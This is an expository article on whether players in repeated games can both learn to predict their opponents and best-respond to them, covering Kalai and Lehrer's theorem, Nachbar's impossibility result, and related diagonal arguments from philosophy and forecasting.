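# Why Players Cannot Both Predict Their Opponents and Best-Respond to Them

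## Repeated games, beliefs and what it takes to learn an opponent

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each sees everything that has happened so far. Economists have studied learning in such games largely to justify the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. Players who meet only once have no obvious way of arriving at an equilibrium. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) describes the standard defence, which is that players will learn to play an equilibrium if they interact repeatedly.

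That defence requires a player to learn what the opponent will do and to choose the best reply given what she has learned. Either is possible on its own, but Nachbar, an economist at Washington University, proved that they conflict when each player allows for a sufficiently varied range of opponents. Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related conflict when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. A computability argument leads to a similar obstacle for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

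### Matching pennies, once and for ever

Matching pennies is the simplest game that shows the conflict. Two players each choose Heads or Tails at the same time. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

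Suppose player 2 plays Heads with probability q. Then player 1 expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from Heads and 1 − 2q from Tails, so she should play Heads if q is above one half and Tails if it is below. Player 2's incentives are the reverse. If either player favours one side, the other's best reply is to play a single side with certainty, and the first player then wants to change. The only equilibrium is for both to randomize 50:50, which gives each an expected payoff of 0. A player who randomizes 50:50 has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, since her coin is as likely to match as not.

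A player never needs to randomize to best-respond. Against an opponent who plays Heads half the time, every choice earns 0 on average, so she may toss a coin but gains nothing by it. Against an opponent who plays Heads 51 per cent of the time, player 1's only best reply is to play Heads for certain.

A single round of matching pennies is called the stage game. In the repeated game, the players play it forever and both see every past move. A strategy is then a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next actions after every possible history of play. "Always Heads" is a strategy, and so is "play whatever the opponent played last time, starting with Tails". Both are pure, meaning that they never randomize. A strategy can also randomize in every round, as "toss a fair coin every round" does.

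Theorists compare endless streams of payoffs using a discount factor δ, the weight, from 0 up to but not including 1, that a player puts on a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which is 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9. A player with δ = 0 cares only about the present round. In repeated matching pennies, the only equilibrium for any discount factor is again for both players to randomize 50:50 in every round, whatever the history of play.

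A best response in the repeated game is a strategy that maximizes expected discounted payoff given what the player believes about her opponent. Some of the theorems also cover players who only nearly maximize this payoff, but a strategy can be nearly optimal when judged from the start of the game and still play badly later. Take δ = 0.9 and a strategy that is perfect for a hundred rounds and then picks the losing coin in every round after that. Each mistake lowers that round's payoff by at most 2, so all of them together lower the discounted payoff from the start by at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 20, about 0.0005. Measured from round 101, however, the loss can be as large as 20. The useful standard is therefore the uniform ε-best response, a strategy that stays within ε of the best achievable payoff after every history the player thinks possible, with payoffs measured from that point on.

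### Beliefs are forecasts

A player's belief, or prior, is a probability distribution over the strategies her opponent might be using. By Kuhn's theorem, for every belief there is a single strategy that generates the same probabilities over the course of play, whatever the player herself does. A belief is therefore not a much richer object than a strategy.

If player 1 thinks it equally likely that her opponent always plays Heads and that he always plays Tails, her belief is equivalent to certainty that he tosses a fair coin in round one and repeats the result forever. If she instead thinks he tosses the same biased coin each round, with every probability of Heads equally likely, her belief is equivalent to certainty that, after h Heads in n rounds, he plays Heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). After seven Heads in ten rounds, that probability is 8/12, or two thirds. Several beliefs can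 also be equivalent to the same strategy. Nachbar (2003) points out in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that certainty that the opponent tosses a fair coin every round is observationally equivalent to a uniform belief over all fixed sequences of Heads and Tails.

A strategy gives probabilities for the next move after any history. A Bayesian player's belief about her opponent's strategy therefore gives her a forecast of the opponent's next move after every history.

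She learns to predict if, along the actual path of play, her forecasts come arbitrarily close to the probabilities the opponent is using. If he tosses a fair coin each round, a perfect forecast is always one half, and she doesn't need to predict how the coin lands. She also doesn't need to learn his whole strategy. He may have a plan for what to do if she plays Tails five times in a row, but if she never does that, she can be wrong about the plan forever and still learn to predict his play.

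Here is one update in numbers. Player 1 gives prior weight 0.01 to "always Heads" and 0.99 to "50:50 every round". Her forecast of Heads in the first round is 0.01 + 0.99/2 = 0.505. Then she sees ten Heads in a row. "Always Heads" gave this probability 1, while a fair coin gave it 1/1024. By Bayes's rule the new weight on "always Heads" is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1024) ≈ 0.912,

and her forecast of an eleventh Heads is 0.912 + 0.088/2, about 0.956. The hypothesis overtook its rival after the seventh Heads, and after twenty it has a weight of 0.9999. A small prior weight delays learning by a few rounds and does not prevent it. Had a single Tails appeared, "always Heads" would have dropped to zero at once and her forecast would have been one half from then on, which is exactly right if the coin is fair.

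### Updating without forecasting well

Bayes's rule does not guarantee that forecasts improve. Suppose player 2 has the same prior as player 1, and both play best responses. Player 1 wants to match and thinks Heads slightly more likely, so she plays Heads. Player 2 wants to differ and plays Tails. Player 1 now concludes that her opponent is tossing a fair coin. Every choice is equally good against a fair coin, so playing Heads forever is a best response to her belief. If she does, player 2 sees only Heads, becomes surer that she always plays Heads, and keeps playing Tails. Player 1 loses 1 in every round even though she updates correctly at each step. Her forecast that Heads has probability one half is off by one half in every round after the first.

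A prior that responds to what the opponent does might seem more sensible than this one. Fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning, works that way. Each player assumes that the opponent is tossing a coin of unknown bias, estimates the bias from the moves so far, and plays the best reply. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) follows two such players through matching pennies. Player 1 starts as if she had already seen 1.5 Heads and 2 Tails, and player 2 as if he had seen 2 Heads and 1.5 Tails. Over seven rounds player 1 plays T, T, T, H, H, H, H and player 2 plays T, H, H, H, H, H, T. Before round seven player 1's tally is 6.5 Heads to 3 Tails, so she puts the chance of Heads at 68 per cent. But player 2's best reply, given his own tally, is Tails, and he plays it with certainty.

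In the long run each player plays Heads and Tails equally often, and each comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin. Nachbar observes that along typical paths neither player ever randomizes. The frequencies of their moves match the equilibrium, which is good enough for some purposes. But the players still predict each other badly, because each assigns a probability of about one half to a move that the other is certain to make or certain not to make.

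### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Unlike these others, the player who discovered "always Heads" had a prior that included her opponent's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that this is enough for players to learn to predict each other. Suppose that the players of a discounted repeated game each know their own payoffs, best-respond to their own beliefs, and give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using, a condition called the grain of truth. Then they eventually predict the future play of the game accurately, and their play comes to resemble that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They need not know each other's payoffs, and their priors may differ widely.

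A prior that gives the truth positive weight α is enough for prediction because it gives any course of events at least α times its true probability. The true probability of what has happened so far is therefore never more than 1/α times the believed probability. On average, an error of size d in the forecast of Heads adds at least 2d² to the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one. That logarithm can never exceed ln(1/α), which is about 4.6 for α = 0.01. Errors of 0.1 or more add at least 0.02 each on average, so the player can expect to make at most 230 of them in the whole infinite game. In the example above, with ten Heads and more to come, there are only nine. The sum of the squared errors is finite, so the errors must die away.

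Kalai and Lehrer's own result is more general and extends a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It rests on a weaker condition called absolute continuity, which requires that any set of infinite courses of play with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also have positive probability under each player's belief. Meeting this requirement for finite courses of play is not enough. A player who is certain that she faces a fair coin gives positive probability to any finite run of Heads but zero probability to Heads forever. If the coin in fact always lands Heads, her forecast stays at one half and she never learns.

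The step from accurate prediction to equilibrium is smaller, because a player who best-responds to a nearly correct forecast is nearly best-responding to the real opponent, as a Nash equilibrium requires. The survey article *Belief Learning* adds two qualifications. First, the equilibrium is one of the repeated game, which usually has very many equilibria when players are patient, including some that look nothing like repeated play of the stage game's equilibrium. Second, only the course of play converges. Players may never correct wrong beliefs about what would happen if someone deviated, so their strategies need not form an equilibrium, though some equilibrium always produces approximately the same play.

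It is harder to explain where the grain of truth comes from. Player 1 in the losing example could have protected herself by giving some weight to "always Tails". But then her best response would have been to watch and switch, and player 2, who allowed only for "always Heads" and a fair coin, would have had no grain of truth. If he also allows for opponents who watch and switch, his own best response changes again. The theorem assumes that each player's best response falls within what the other allows for, and it does not explain how two people who have never met would arrive at such priors.

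### A class that contains its own best responses

In some games they can. The standard example, which goes back to Kalai and Lehrer, is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

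In a single round, defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Repetition changes this because the other player can retaliate. A player using the grim-trigger strategy g(T) cooperates before round T and defects from then on, but if anyone defects earlier, she defects in every later round. A player using g(∞) never defects first, and a player using g(1) defects from the start.

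Suppose each player is certain that the other uses some strategy in this family, with any prior weights over its members. Then each player has a best response that is also in the family. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to defect too and collect 1 a round instead of 0. Until then, the history contains only cooperation, so players have nothing to react to and need only choose the round in which to defect first. Every such choice gives a strategy in the family.

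The choice depends on the prior and on δ. Compared with defecting now, cooperating now and defecting next round loses 1 this round and gains 3 next round if the opponent is still cooperating then. Waiting at least one more round is better whenever δ times the probability that he cooperates both now and next round exceeds one third. With δ = 0.9, that probability must be above 0.37. A player who knew that her opponent would first defect in round 5 would defect in round 4.

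Now suppose both players have δ = 0.9 and give weight 0.4 to g(∞) and 0.06 to each of g(1) to g(10). The probability of continued cooperation never falls below the threshold, so both players choose g(∞) and cooperate forever. Each has therefore given weight 0.4 to the other's actual strategy. Every round of cooperation rules out one of the early defectors and makes the remaining ones more likely, so the forecast chance of defection rises from 0.06 in round one to 0.13 in round ten, then falls to zero in round eleven. With more pessimistic priors, both players would eventually defect forever. In both cases they learn to predict each other, best-respond, and end up in a Nash equilibrium, as the theorem requires.

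The family is very small, though. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, destroys the property, because the best response to the enlarged prior is no longer in the family. A player who thinks her opponent may be playing tit-for-tat may want to defect, then cooperate again and see whether the opponent does the same. No strategy in the family does this. In their experience such a breakdown is typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the environment she is reasoning about.

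The grain of truth problem, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) calls it, is to find a reasonably large class of strategies over which players can hold beliefs that satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, and which also contains the players' best responses to those beliefs. Two easy ways to make a class contain its own best responses don't solve the problem. If each player allows only for the other's part in a single Nash equilibrium, the players have nothing to learn. If the class contains every strategy, no prior lets a player learn to predict every possible opponent. Until 2016, according to Leike and colleagues, the only classes known to solve the problem were toy examples like the grim triggers. Nachbar's impossibility theorem rules out many of the natural candidates for anything larger.

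## Why no forecaster can predict every opponent

The grim-trigger players could learn to predict each other because each had ruled out almost everything else the other might do. A more open-minded player might rule out nothing, but then she cannot be sure of learning to predict her opponent, whatever her prior. This is true whether or not she chooses best responses.

### An opponent who does the opposite

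Suppose the opponent can play Left or Right, and the player has a rule, derived from a Bayesian prior or anything else, that turns every history of play into a probability that the opponent will play Left next. In a footnote to his 1996 paper, Nachbar constructs an opponent whom the rule fails to predict. This opponent plays Left for certain when the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right for certain otherwise. The forecast is therefore wrong by at least one half in every round.

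Take the rule from the previous section that adds one imaginary observation of each move to the record, so that after L Lefts in n rounds the forecast of Left is (L + 1)/(n + 2). The first six rounds go like this:

| Round | Lefts so far | Forecast of Left | Opponent plays | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | Left | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | Right | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | Left | 1/2 |
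| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | Right | 3/5 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | Left | 1/2 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | Right | 4/7 |

The opponent alternates between Left and Right. The player's forecasts settle near one half, the correct long-run frequency of Left, but she never notices the pattern because her rule only counts how often each action has been played.

She could repair the rule by giving a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis "alternate, starting with Left", which lifts her first forecast just above one half. But a different opponent defeats the new rule. He plays Right in round one, which reduces the weight on alternation to zero, and continues Left, Left, Right, Left, Right. From round three onwards he alternates exactly as the first opponent did, but she has already ruled alternation out.

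Neither opponent is inherently hard to predict. A player who was certain from the start that her opponent would alternate would never mispredict him. Every opponent has a rule that forecasts him perfectly, but no single rule forecasts all opponents well. The opponent also doesn't need to know anything about the player's rule. His strategy gives an action after every history, so it belongs to the set of all strategies whether or not anyone has a reason to play it.

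Every belief is equivalent to a single forecasting rule, so every belief has an opponent of this kind. No prior therefore lets a player learn to predict all possible strategies. This is true even under the weaker standard in Nachbar's 2003 paper, which requires only that forecasts become accurate in a share of rounds that tends to one, because forecasts against such an opponent are never accurate.

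### Which sets of opponents a player can learn

A player can learn any set of strategies that she can put in a list. She gives the first strategy a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so every strategy on the list has positive weight, or a grain of truth. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a bound on the prediction loss this adds. A forecaster's loss in each round is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. On any sequence of moves, the player's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who used the k-th strategy on the list by at most k. If her opponent uses the twentieth strategy, not knowing this adds at most 20 units to her loss over the whole game, even if the list is infinite.

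Mathematicians call such sets countable, and they can include a wide variety of strategies. The strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds and use only fractions as probabilities form a countable set. So do all the strategies that a computer program can carry out, though the player may then need forecasts that no program can compute. This problem comes up again when both players are programs.

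The set of all strategies is uncountable, meaning that no list contains all its members. Nachbar informally explains that no forecaster can learn to predict every strategy in it because a player has only countably many finite histories to learn from and uncountably many continuations to tell apart. But some uncountable sets are learnable, such as the set of all coins of fixed bias. A player who thinks every bias equally likely gives each one a weight of zero, so she has no grain of truth. Yet if the opponent plays Left 30 per cent of the time, her forecast after 400 rounds will typically be within two or three percentage points of 0.3, and it keeps improving.

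She learns less than a player with a grain of truth would. The opponent's long-run share of Lefts is certain to be 0.3, and she gives probability zero to its being exactly 0.3, so she never becomes accurate about the whole infinite future. Her forecasts of the next move still become accurate. According to Nachbar, a result of Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky extends this to other sets of strategies described by a finite number of parameters, provided that a small change in the parameters changes a strategy's probabilities only by a small proportion after every history.

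Suppose instead that the opponent writes down an endless list of Lefts and Rights in advance and ignores everything the player does. The set of all such fixed sequences is the same size as the set of coins, since any bias between 0 and 1 can be written as an endless string of binary digits. Yet no player can learn the fixed sequences. If she uses a pure strategy, the moves of the opponent who does the opposite form one of them. The two sets differ in how much the past reveals about the future. After four hundred tosses of a coin, a player can estimate the chances on the next toss well, but four hundred entries of an arbitrary sequence give her no information about the next entry. For every sequence in the set that continues with Left, there is another that is identical up to that point and continues with Right.

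### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Philosophers made this argument before game theorists did. Rudolf Carnap hoped to build an inductive logic that would assign each prediction a "degree of confirmation", a probability measuring how strongly the observations support it. In a 1963 essay, Hilary Putnam argued that no definition of degree of confirmation could be adequate. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs the argument as a conflict between two requirements. If the observations follow a pattern that a computer could generate, then from some point on a prediction method should always give the next case of the pattern a probability above one half. The method should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

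Putnam considered a row of objects, each of which either has some property or lacks it, and a computable method for predicting which. If the method gives the first object a probability above one half of having the property, the object lacks it. Otherwise, the object has it. Each later object is set the same way, using the probability the method gives after seeing the earlier objects. The method therefore never gives what actually happens a probability above one half. A computer can generate this pattern because it can run the method. Nachbar's opponent follows the same rule, playing Left where Putnam's object would have the property. Nachbar does not require the method to be computable, so his version covers every forecasting rule, but the opponent may then be one that no computer could play.

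Carnap replied that he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which each case depends on a fixed number of cases immediately before it. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish it, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well. In a repeated game, Carnap's restriction amounts to learning only the opponents with bounded memory.

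Putnam's own alternative was to list the hypotheses proposed so far and adopt the first one that fits the data. If the true hypothesis is ever proposed, someone using this method will eventually accept it and never give it up. Sterkenburg argues that Putnam's method is no better off than Carnap's. Its success depends on which hypotheses people propose, much as a Bayesian's success depends on which ones her prior includes.

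### The weather forecaster

Statisticians reached the same construction by studying weather forecasting. In 1982 A. P. Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster is always certain that she will be well calibrated, meaning that it will rain on 30 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior is well calibrated in every possible climate. In his counterexample, the chance of rain depends on the forecast so that the two never agree. For example, the true chance is 80 per cent whenever the forecaster says 30 per cent.

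In his comment on that article, "The Impossibility of Inductive Inference", Dawid removed the chance element, so that it rains if the forecast probability is below one half and stays dry otherwise. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, points out that the result is odd because the weather looks computable, so some other forecaster could predict it perfectly, yet this one is always wrong. Dawid concluded that "there is no universal algorithm" for induction. Nachbar credits him with observing that no belief can learn every possible process.

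In a comment that followed Dawid's, Mark Schervish asked how common such failures are. He showed that every forecaster is badly calibrated on uncountably many sequences, and that uncountably many sequences defeat all computable forecasters at once. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid answered in another paper that year that every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences that defeat all computable forecasters, so in one sense those sequences must be rare.

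Belot disputes this in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*. He imagines two players who take turns writing a sequence of daily weather, each adding as many days as they like. One tries to discredit the forecaster by writing snow whenever the forecast probability of snow is below one half and no snow otherwise. She continues each turn until the average error on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days is at least a quarter. Because she gets infinitely many turns, the two averages cannot both converge to zero, whatever the other player writes. Topologists call a property of sequences typical when a player in this game can always force it, so failure of calibration is typical in this sense.

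So the failures are rare by Dawid's measure of size and typical by Belot's. Dawid's measure comes from the priors of the forecasters whose reliability is in doubt, while Belot's does not depend on how likely any sequence is. Neither shows how often a real opponent would cause such a failure.

Belot notes that randomizing over her forecasts does not help the forecaster if the weather can respond to the probability she announces each day. When the weather cannot do this, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed, a randomizing forecaster can be well calibrated on every sequence. But as with fictitious play, good long-run averages do not amount to prediction. Vovk gives the example of a rule that starts at one half and then forecasts, with certainty, whatever happened last time. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so their sum never exceeds one half on any sequence. Against the alternating opponent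 in the table, this rule would be completely wrong in every round after the first.

### Partners who adapt

A player may care less about predicting her opponent than about doing well against him. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves an impossibility result about payoffs. In each round, Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice earns 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The paper compares Alice's long-run average payoff with what she would have earned by playing the best single action from the start, given how Bob would have reacted to it.

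Bob could defeat her trivially by refusing to cooperate after one wrong move, so the theorem excludes such partners. It requires that if Alice ever commits to an action for good, her average payoff from then on tends to a value that depends only on the action and not on what happened before. Bob always forgives. Even so, for any learning method Alice uses, there is a forgiving Bob against whom she falls short of the best single action by at least

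½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ is a positive number as small as one likes (here it has nothing to do with discounting). With ten actions the shortfall is about 0.32, and with very many it approaches one half.

The proof depends on whether Alice eventually stops experimenting. If she does, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled on an action. After that, he matches her whenever she plays the action she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps playing at random. With ten actions, she probably ends up earning 0.1 a round when she could have earned 1. If she never stops experimenting, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action and plays at random for at least that long before he starts to match her. Any action would eventually have earned her 1 a round if she had kept playing it, but she nearly always switches too soon. If she sometimes settles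 and sometimes doesn't, Bob uses whichever of these strategies harms her more, which is why the general bound is lower. In these cases Bob's strategy may not be computable, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable Alice could succeed against every computable, forgiving Bob.

Alice can do badly even if her forecasts are accurate. Once she has settled on the wrong action, Bob really does play at random, and she can predict this perfectly. She is wrong about what he would do if she played something else, and the moves she sees give her no evidence about that. Conversely, a wrong forecast does not hurt a player in the prisoner's dilemma who cares only about the present round, because she defects whatever she predicts.

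### Would a rational opponent play this way?

Nachbar's construction does not use payoffs, so it shows that some opponent defeats the forecaster, but not that an opponent pursuing his own interests would. Suppose two drivers meet every day on a narrow road and want to choose the same side. An opponent who went Left whenever the other driver expected Right would crash every day. He does better to pick a side and stay there, and the frequency rule soon predicts his choice well. After four Lefts in a row, it gives Left a probability of 5/6.

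Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting Bob in a similar way. For example, one could assume that he adapts to Alice only if, given his beliefs about her, he expects a higher payoff from adapting than from any simpler strategy. They leave finding methods that succeed against such partners to later work.

In matching pennies, the opponent who does the opposite is harder to dismiss. Suppose player 1, who wants to match, uses the frequency rule from the table, cares only about the present round, and plays Right whenever her forecast is exactly one half. Over the six rounds she plays Right, Left, Right, Left, Right, Left, and player 2 wins every time, so no strategy could be better for him. But to choose this strategy deliberately, he would have to know both her forecasting rule and how she breaks ties, and the construction doesn't explain how he could have learned them.

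## Nachbar's theorem: three requirements that cannot be met together

Nachbar's theorem concerns the strategies that each player considers possible before the game starts, and it applies even when these are few and simple. It does not require anyone to know another player's forecasting rule, whereas an opponent who does the opposite of every forecast must know it.

### Three strategies for matching pennies

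In one of Nachbar's examples, each player thinks the other is using one of three strategies: tossing a fair coin every round, always playing Heads, or always playing Tails. The players may disagree about how likely each strategy is, but both give all three a probability above zero.

Each player can learn any of the three strategies. Suppose player 1 gives each a weight of one third, and player 2 always plays Heads. The first Heads rules out "always Tails" and raises player 1's forecast of another Heads to 5/6. After five Heads the forecast is above 0.98. If player 2 tosses a coin instead, player 1 will eventually see both sides. Only 50:50 is then possible, and her forecast is correctly one half from then on.

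But none of the three strategies is a best response to such a belief. Suppose that player 1, who wants to match, gives weight 0.5 to 50:50, 0.3 to always Heads and 0.2 to always Tails, and that δ is 0.9. Tossing a coin earns her 0. Always playing Heads earns an expected 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a round, which is worth 1 over the whole game. She does much better by playing Heads in round one and then, in every later round, whatever player 2 played in round one. She still expects 0.1 in round one, but after that she wins every round if he is using either of the constant strategies, so she expects 0.5 a round. Her total is 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6, and no strategy earns more. This strategy is not among the three because none of them depends on what the opponent does.

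If she were certain of her opponent's strategy, these three strategies would be enough. Always Heads is a best response to always Heads, always Tails is a best response to always Tails, and anything is a best response to 50:50. The set contains a best response to each of its members, but not to a belief that gives some probability to all three.

Suppose now that both players watch and switch in this way. From round two on, player 1 plays whatever player 2 played in round one, and player 2, who wants to differ, plays the opposite of what player 1 played in round one. Play then depends entirely on the first round (player 1's move comes first):

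| Round one | Every later round | Who wins every later round |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | Heads, Tails | Player 2 |
| Heads, Tails | Tails, Tails | Player 1 |
| Tails, Heads | Heads, Heads | Player 1 |
| Tails, Tails | Tails, Heads | Player 2 |

Whoever loses round one wins every round after it. In the top row, player 1 wins with Heads and stays with Heads, while player 2 switches to Tails. By the end of round two, player 1 has seen player 2 play both sides, so she is certain that he is tossing a coin. Any move does equally well against a coin, but if she keeps playing Heads, she loses 1 a round and never revises her forecast, just like the losing player in the first section. In equilibrium, each of the four pairs of moves would come up about a quarter of the time, and the chance of seeing the same pair in ten given rounds would be about four in a million.

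Once Player 1 is sure that her opponent is tossing a coin, she could just as well toss one too, and on average she would lose nothing more. Nachbar argues only that the model does not rule out the fixed patterns, not that they are likely.

The failure also occurs when the players' interests are aligned. If both want to match but one starts with Heads and the other with Tails, each switches to what the other just played, and they fail to match in every later round, while each is certain that the other is tossing a coin. Nachbar grants that real people would probably find a way to talk, but the aim was to explain equilibrium by repeated play alone.

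Play would resemble the equilibrium if both players chose 50:50. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would then apply, since each player gives 50:50 some weight. But 50:50 is a best response only for a player who gives the other two strategies zero weight. With weights of 0.98 on 50:50 and 0.01 on each of the others, watching and switching is still worth 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, while playing 50:50 is worth 0.

A player who must hand one of the three strategies to a referee, and so cannot switch, is indifferent among them if her weights on always Heads and always Tails are exactly equal. If the weights differ, she strictly prefers one of the constant strategies. So players end up at 50:50 only if their beliefs were in equilibrium from the start, or if they cannot switch and their beliefs happen to balance exactly.

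### Learnability and consistency

Nachbar's theorem shows that letting the players allow for more strategies, including ones that watch and switch, does not solve the problem as long as the larger set meets a modest requirement for variety.

Let S₁ be a set of strategies for player 1 and S₂ a set for player 2. One can think of S₂ as the opponent's strategies that player 1 allows for, and of S₁ as those that player 2 allows for. Nachbar fixes the players' beliefs and asks which sets of strategies meet his conditions under them. He does not define the sets as the strategies to which the beliefs give weight, because equivalent beliefs can give weight to quite different strategies. For example, certainty that the opponent tosses a fair coin each round is equivalent to a uniform belief over all fixed sequences of actions.

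The sets are *learnable* if each player learns to predict the other whenever both use strategies from the sets. Formally, for any σ₁ in S₁ and σ₂ in S₂, Player 1's belief must give positive probability to every finite history that σ₁ and σ₂ can produce. Also, for every η > 0, the share of rounds in which her forecast is within η of σ₂'s probabilities must tend to 1 with probability one. Player 2's belief must meet the same conditions with the roles reversed.

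The sets are *consistent* if, for every ε > 0, S₁ contains a uniform ε-best response to player 1's belief and S₂ contains one to player 2's. Since S₁ is also the set of strategies that player 2 allows for, player 1 can then respond almost optimally with a strategy that player 2 has taken into account.

If sets of strategies were both learnable and consistent, they would provide what Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes. Optimizing players could choose their strategies from these sets and would learn to predict each other, and play would come to resemble an equilibrium.

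### The diversity condition

Sets that are learnable and consistent are easy to find. In matching pennies, for example, each set can contain only the 50:50 strategy, with each player certain that the other will use it. But these players have nothing to learn, so Nachbar adds a condition that keeps the sets from being built around an equilibrium. He calls it CS, after its two parts, caution and symmetry.

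1. There is a number ξ between 0 and 1 such that, for every strategy σ in either set, the same set contains a pure strategy which, after every history, plays an action that σ chooses with probability greater than ξ.
2. For every pure strategy s₁ in S₁, and every function γ that matches each of player 1's actions with one of player 2's, S₂ contains a pure strategy s₂ such that, when s₁ and s₂ play each other, s₂ answers player 1's action a with γ(a) in a share of rounds that tends to 1. The same is true with the players exchanged.

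Nachbar (2005) calls the whole condition CSP. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) restates the definitions from that article, in which the first part of the condition is P, for pure strategies, and the second is CS.

The first part requires a player who thinks a randomizing strategy possible to think at least one nearby pure strategy possible too. Suppose player 1 allows for an opponent who plays Heads with probability 0.7 after a win and 0.4 after a loss. One nearby pure strategy is to play Heads after a win and Tails after a loss, since the original plays each of those actions with probability at least 0.6. The randomizing strategy is this simpler pattern with randomness added, so a prudent player who allows for the randomizing strategy should also allow for the simpler one. Nachbar also shows that the main results hold under a slightly weaker version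 of the condition, for players who sometimes make mistakes and so cannot play any pure strategy exactly.

To motivate the second part, Nachbar suggests thinking of a strategy as a black box that takes in the history and outputs an action. All the complexity is inside the box. Relabeling its output, so that Tails comes out wherever Heads did, would take a few extra lines in a computer program. With two actions there are only four ways to relabel: leaving them alone, swapping them, or turning everything into Heads or into Tails.

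Caution means that a player who allows for a strategy also allows for its relabelled versions. Otherwise she might forecast badly forever against an opponent whose behaviour was a trivial variation on something she could have learned, which Nachbar calls "thick-headedness". Symmetry means that a strategy available to one player is available to the other, since both construct strategies in the same way.

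Because both players see the same history, symmetry lets one player's strategy depend on the other's. Suppose player 1 plays whichever side player 2 has chosen more often in the last five rounds. Player 2 can count his own last five moves, work out what she will do next, and respond as he likes. His strategy is no more complicated than hers. CS implies only that his set contains such a strategy, not that he knows how she plays.

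Caution and symmetry together imply the second part of CS, which is weaker because it restricts s₂ only along the actual path of play, and only in most rounds.

### Which sets qualify

CS holds for any set defined by a standard limit on complexity, provided the limit is the same for both players. Nachbar's examples include the strategies that remember only the last k rounds, those a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can carry out, and those a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory) can carry out, with or without coin tosses. Relabelling the output needs no more memory, so a relabelled strategy stays within the limit.

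Small sets can also satisfy CS. The set containing only "always Heads" and "always Tails" does, as does the three-strategy set above. Nachbar takes this as a sign that he is asking for little caution.

The set that contains only 50:50 fails CS because the first part requires a pure strategy. The grim-trigger family from the prisoner's dilemma fails the second part, which requires a strategy that keeps cooperating with someone who always defects. Every grim trigger defects forever once it has met a defection. The family contains its own best responses partly because it leaves out the strategy that keeps cooperating.

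Strategy sets of unequal complexity, such as finite automata for player 1 and Turing machines for player 2, are not symmetric and so fail CS. Nachbar notes that they are still inconsistent under any beliefs that make them learnable, so CS is sufficient for the conflict but not necessary.

In matching pennies, one can have any two of the three properties:

| Strategies that each player allows for | Learnable | Consistent | CS |
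|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 only | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50:50, always Heads, always Tails | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every coin of fixed bias | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every strategy with k rounds of memory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every strategy | No | Yes | Yes |

(The entries for the first four rows assume beliefs that let the players learn the set. The last row holds for any beliefs.)

### The theorem

Nachbar's 2003 working paper, the basis of the 2005 article, shows that for a large class of repeated games no choice of beliefs and strategy sets has all three properties. The theorem has two cases.

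- If neither player has an action in the stage game that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does, there is a threshold δ̄ above 0 such that, for every discount factor below δ̄, sets that are learnable and satisfy CS are not consistent.
- If the stage game meets a further condition, which matching pennies, rock–paper–scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games satisfy, the same is true for every discount factor.

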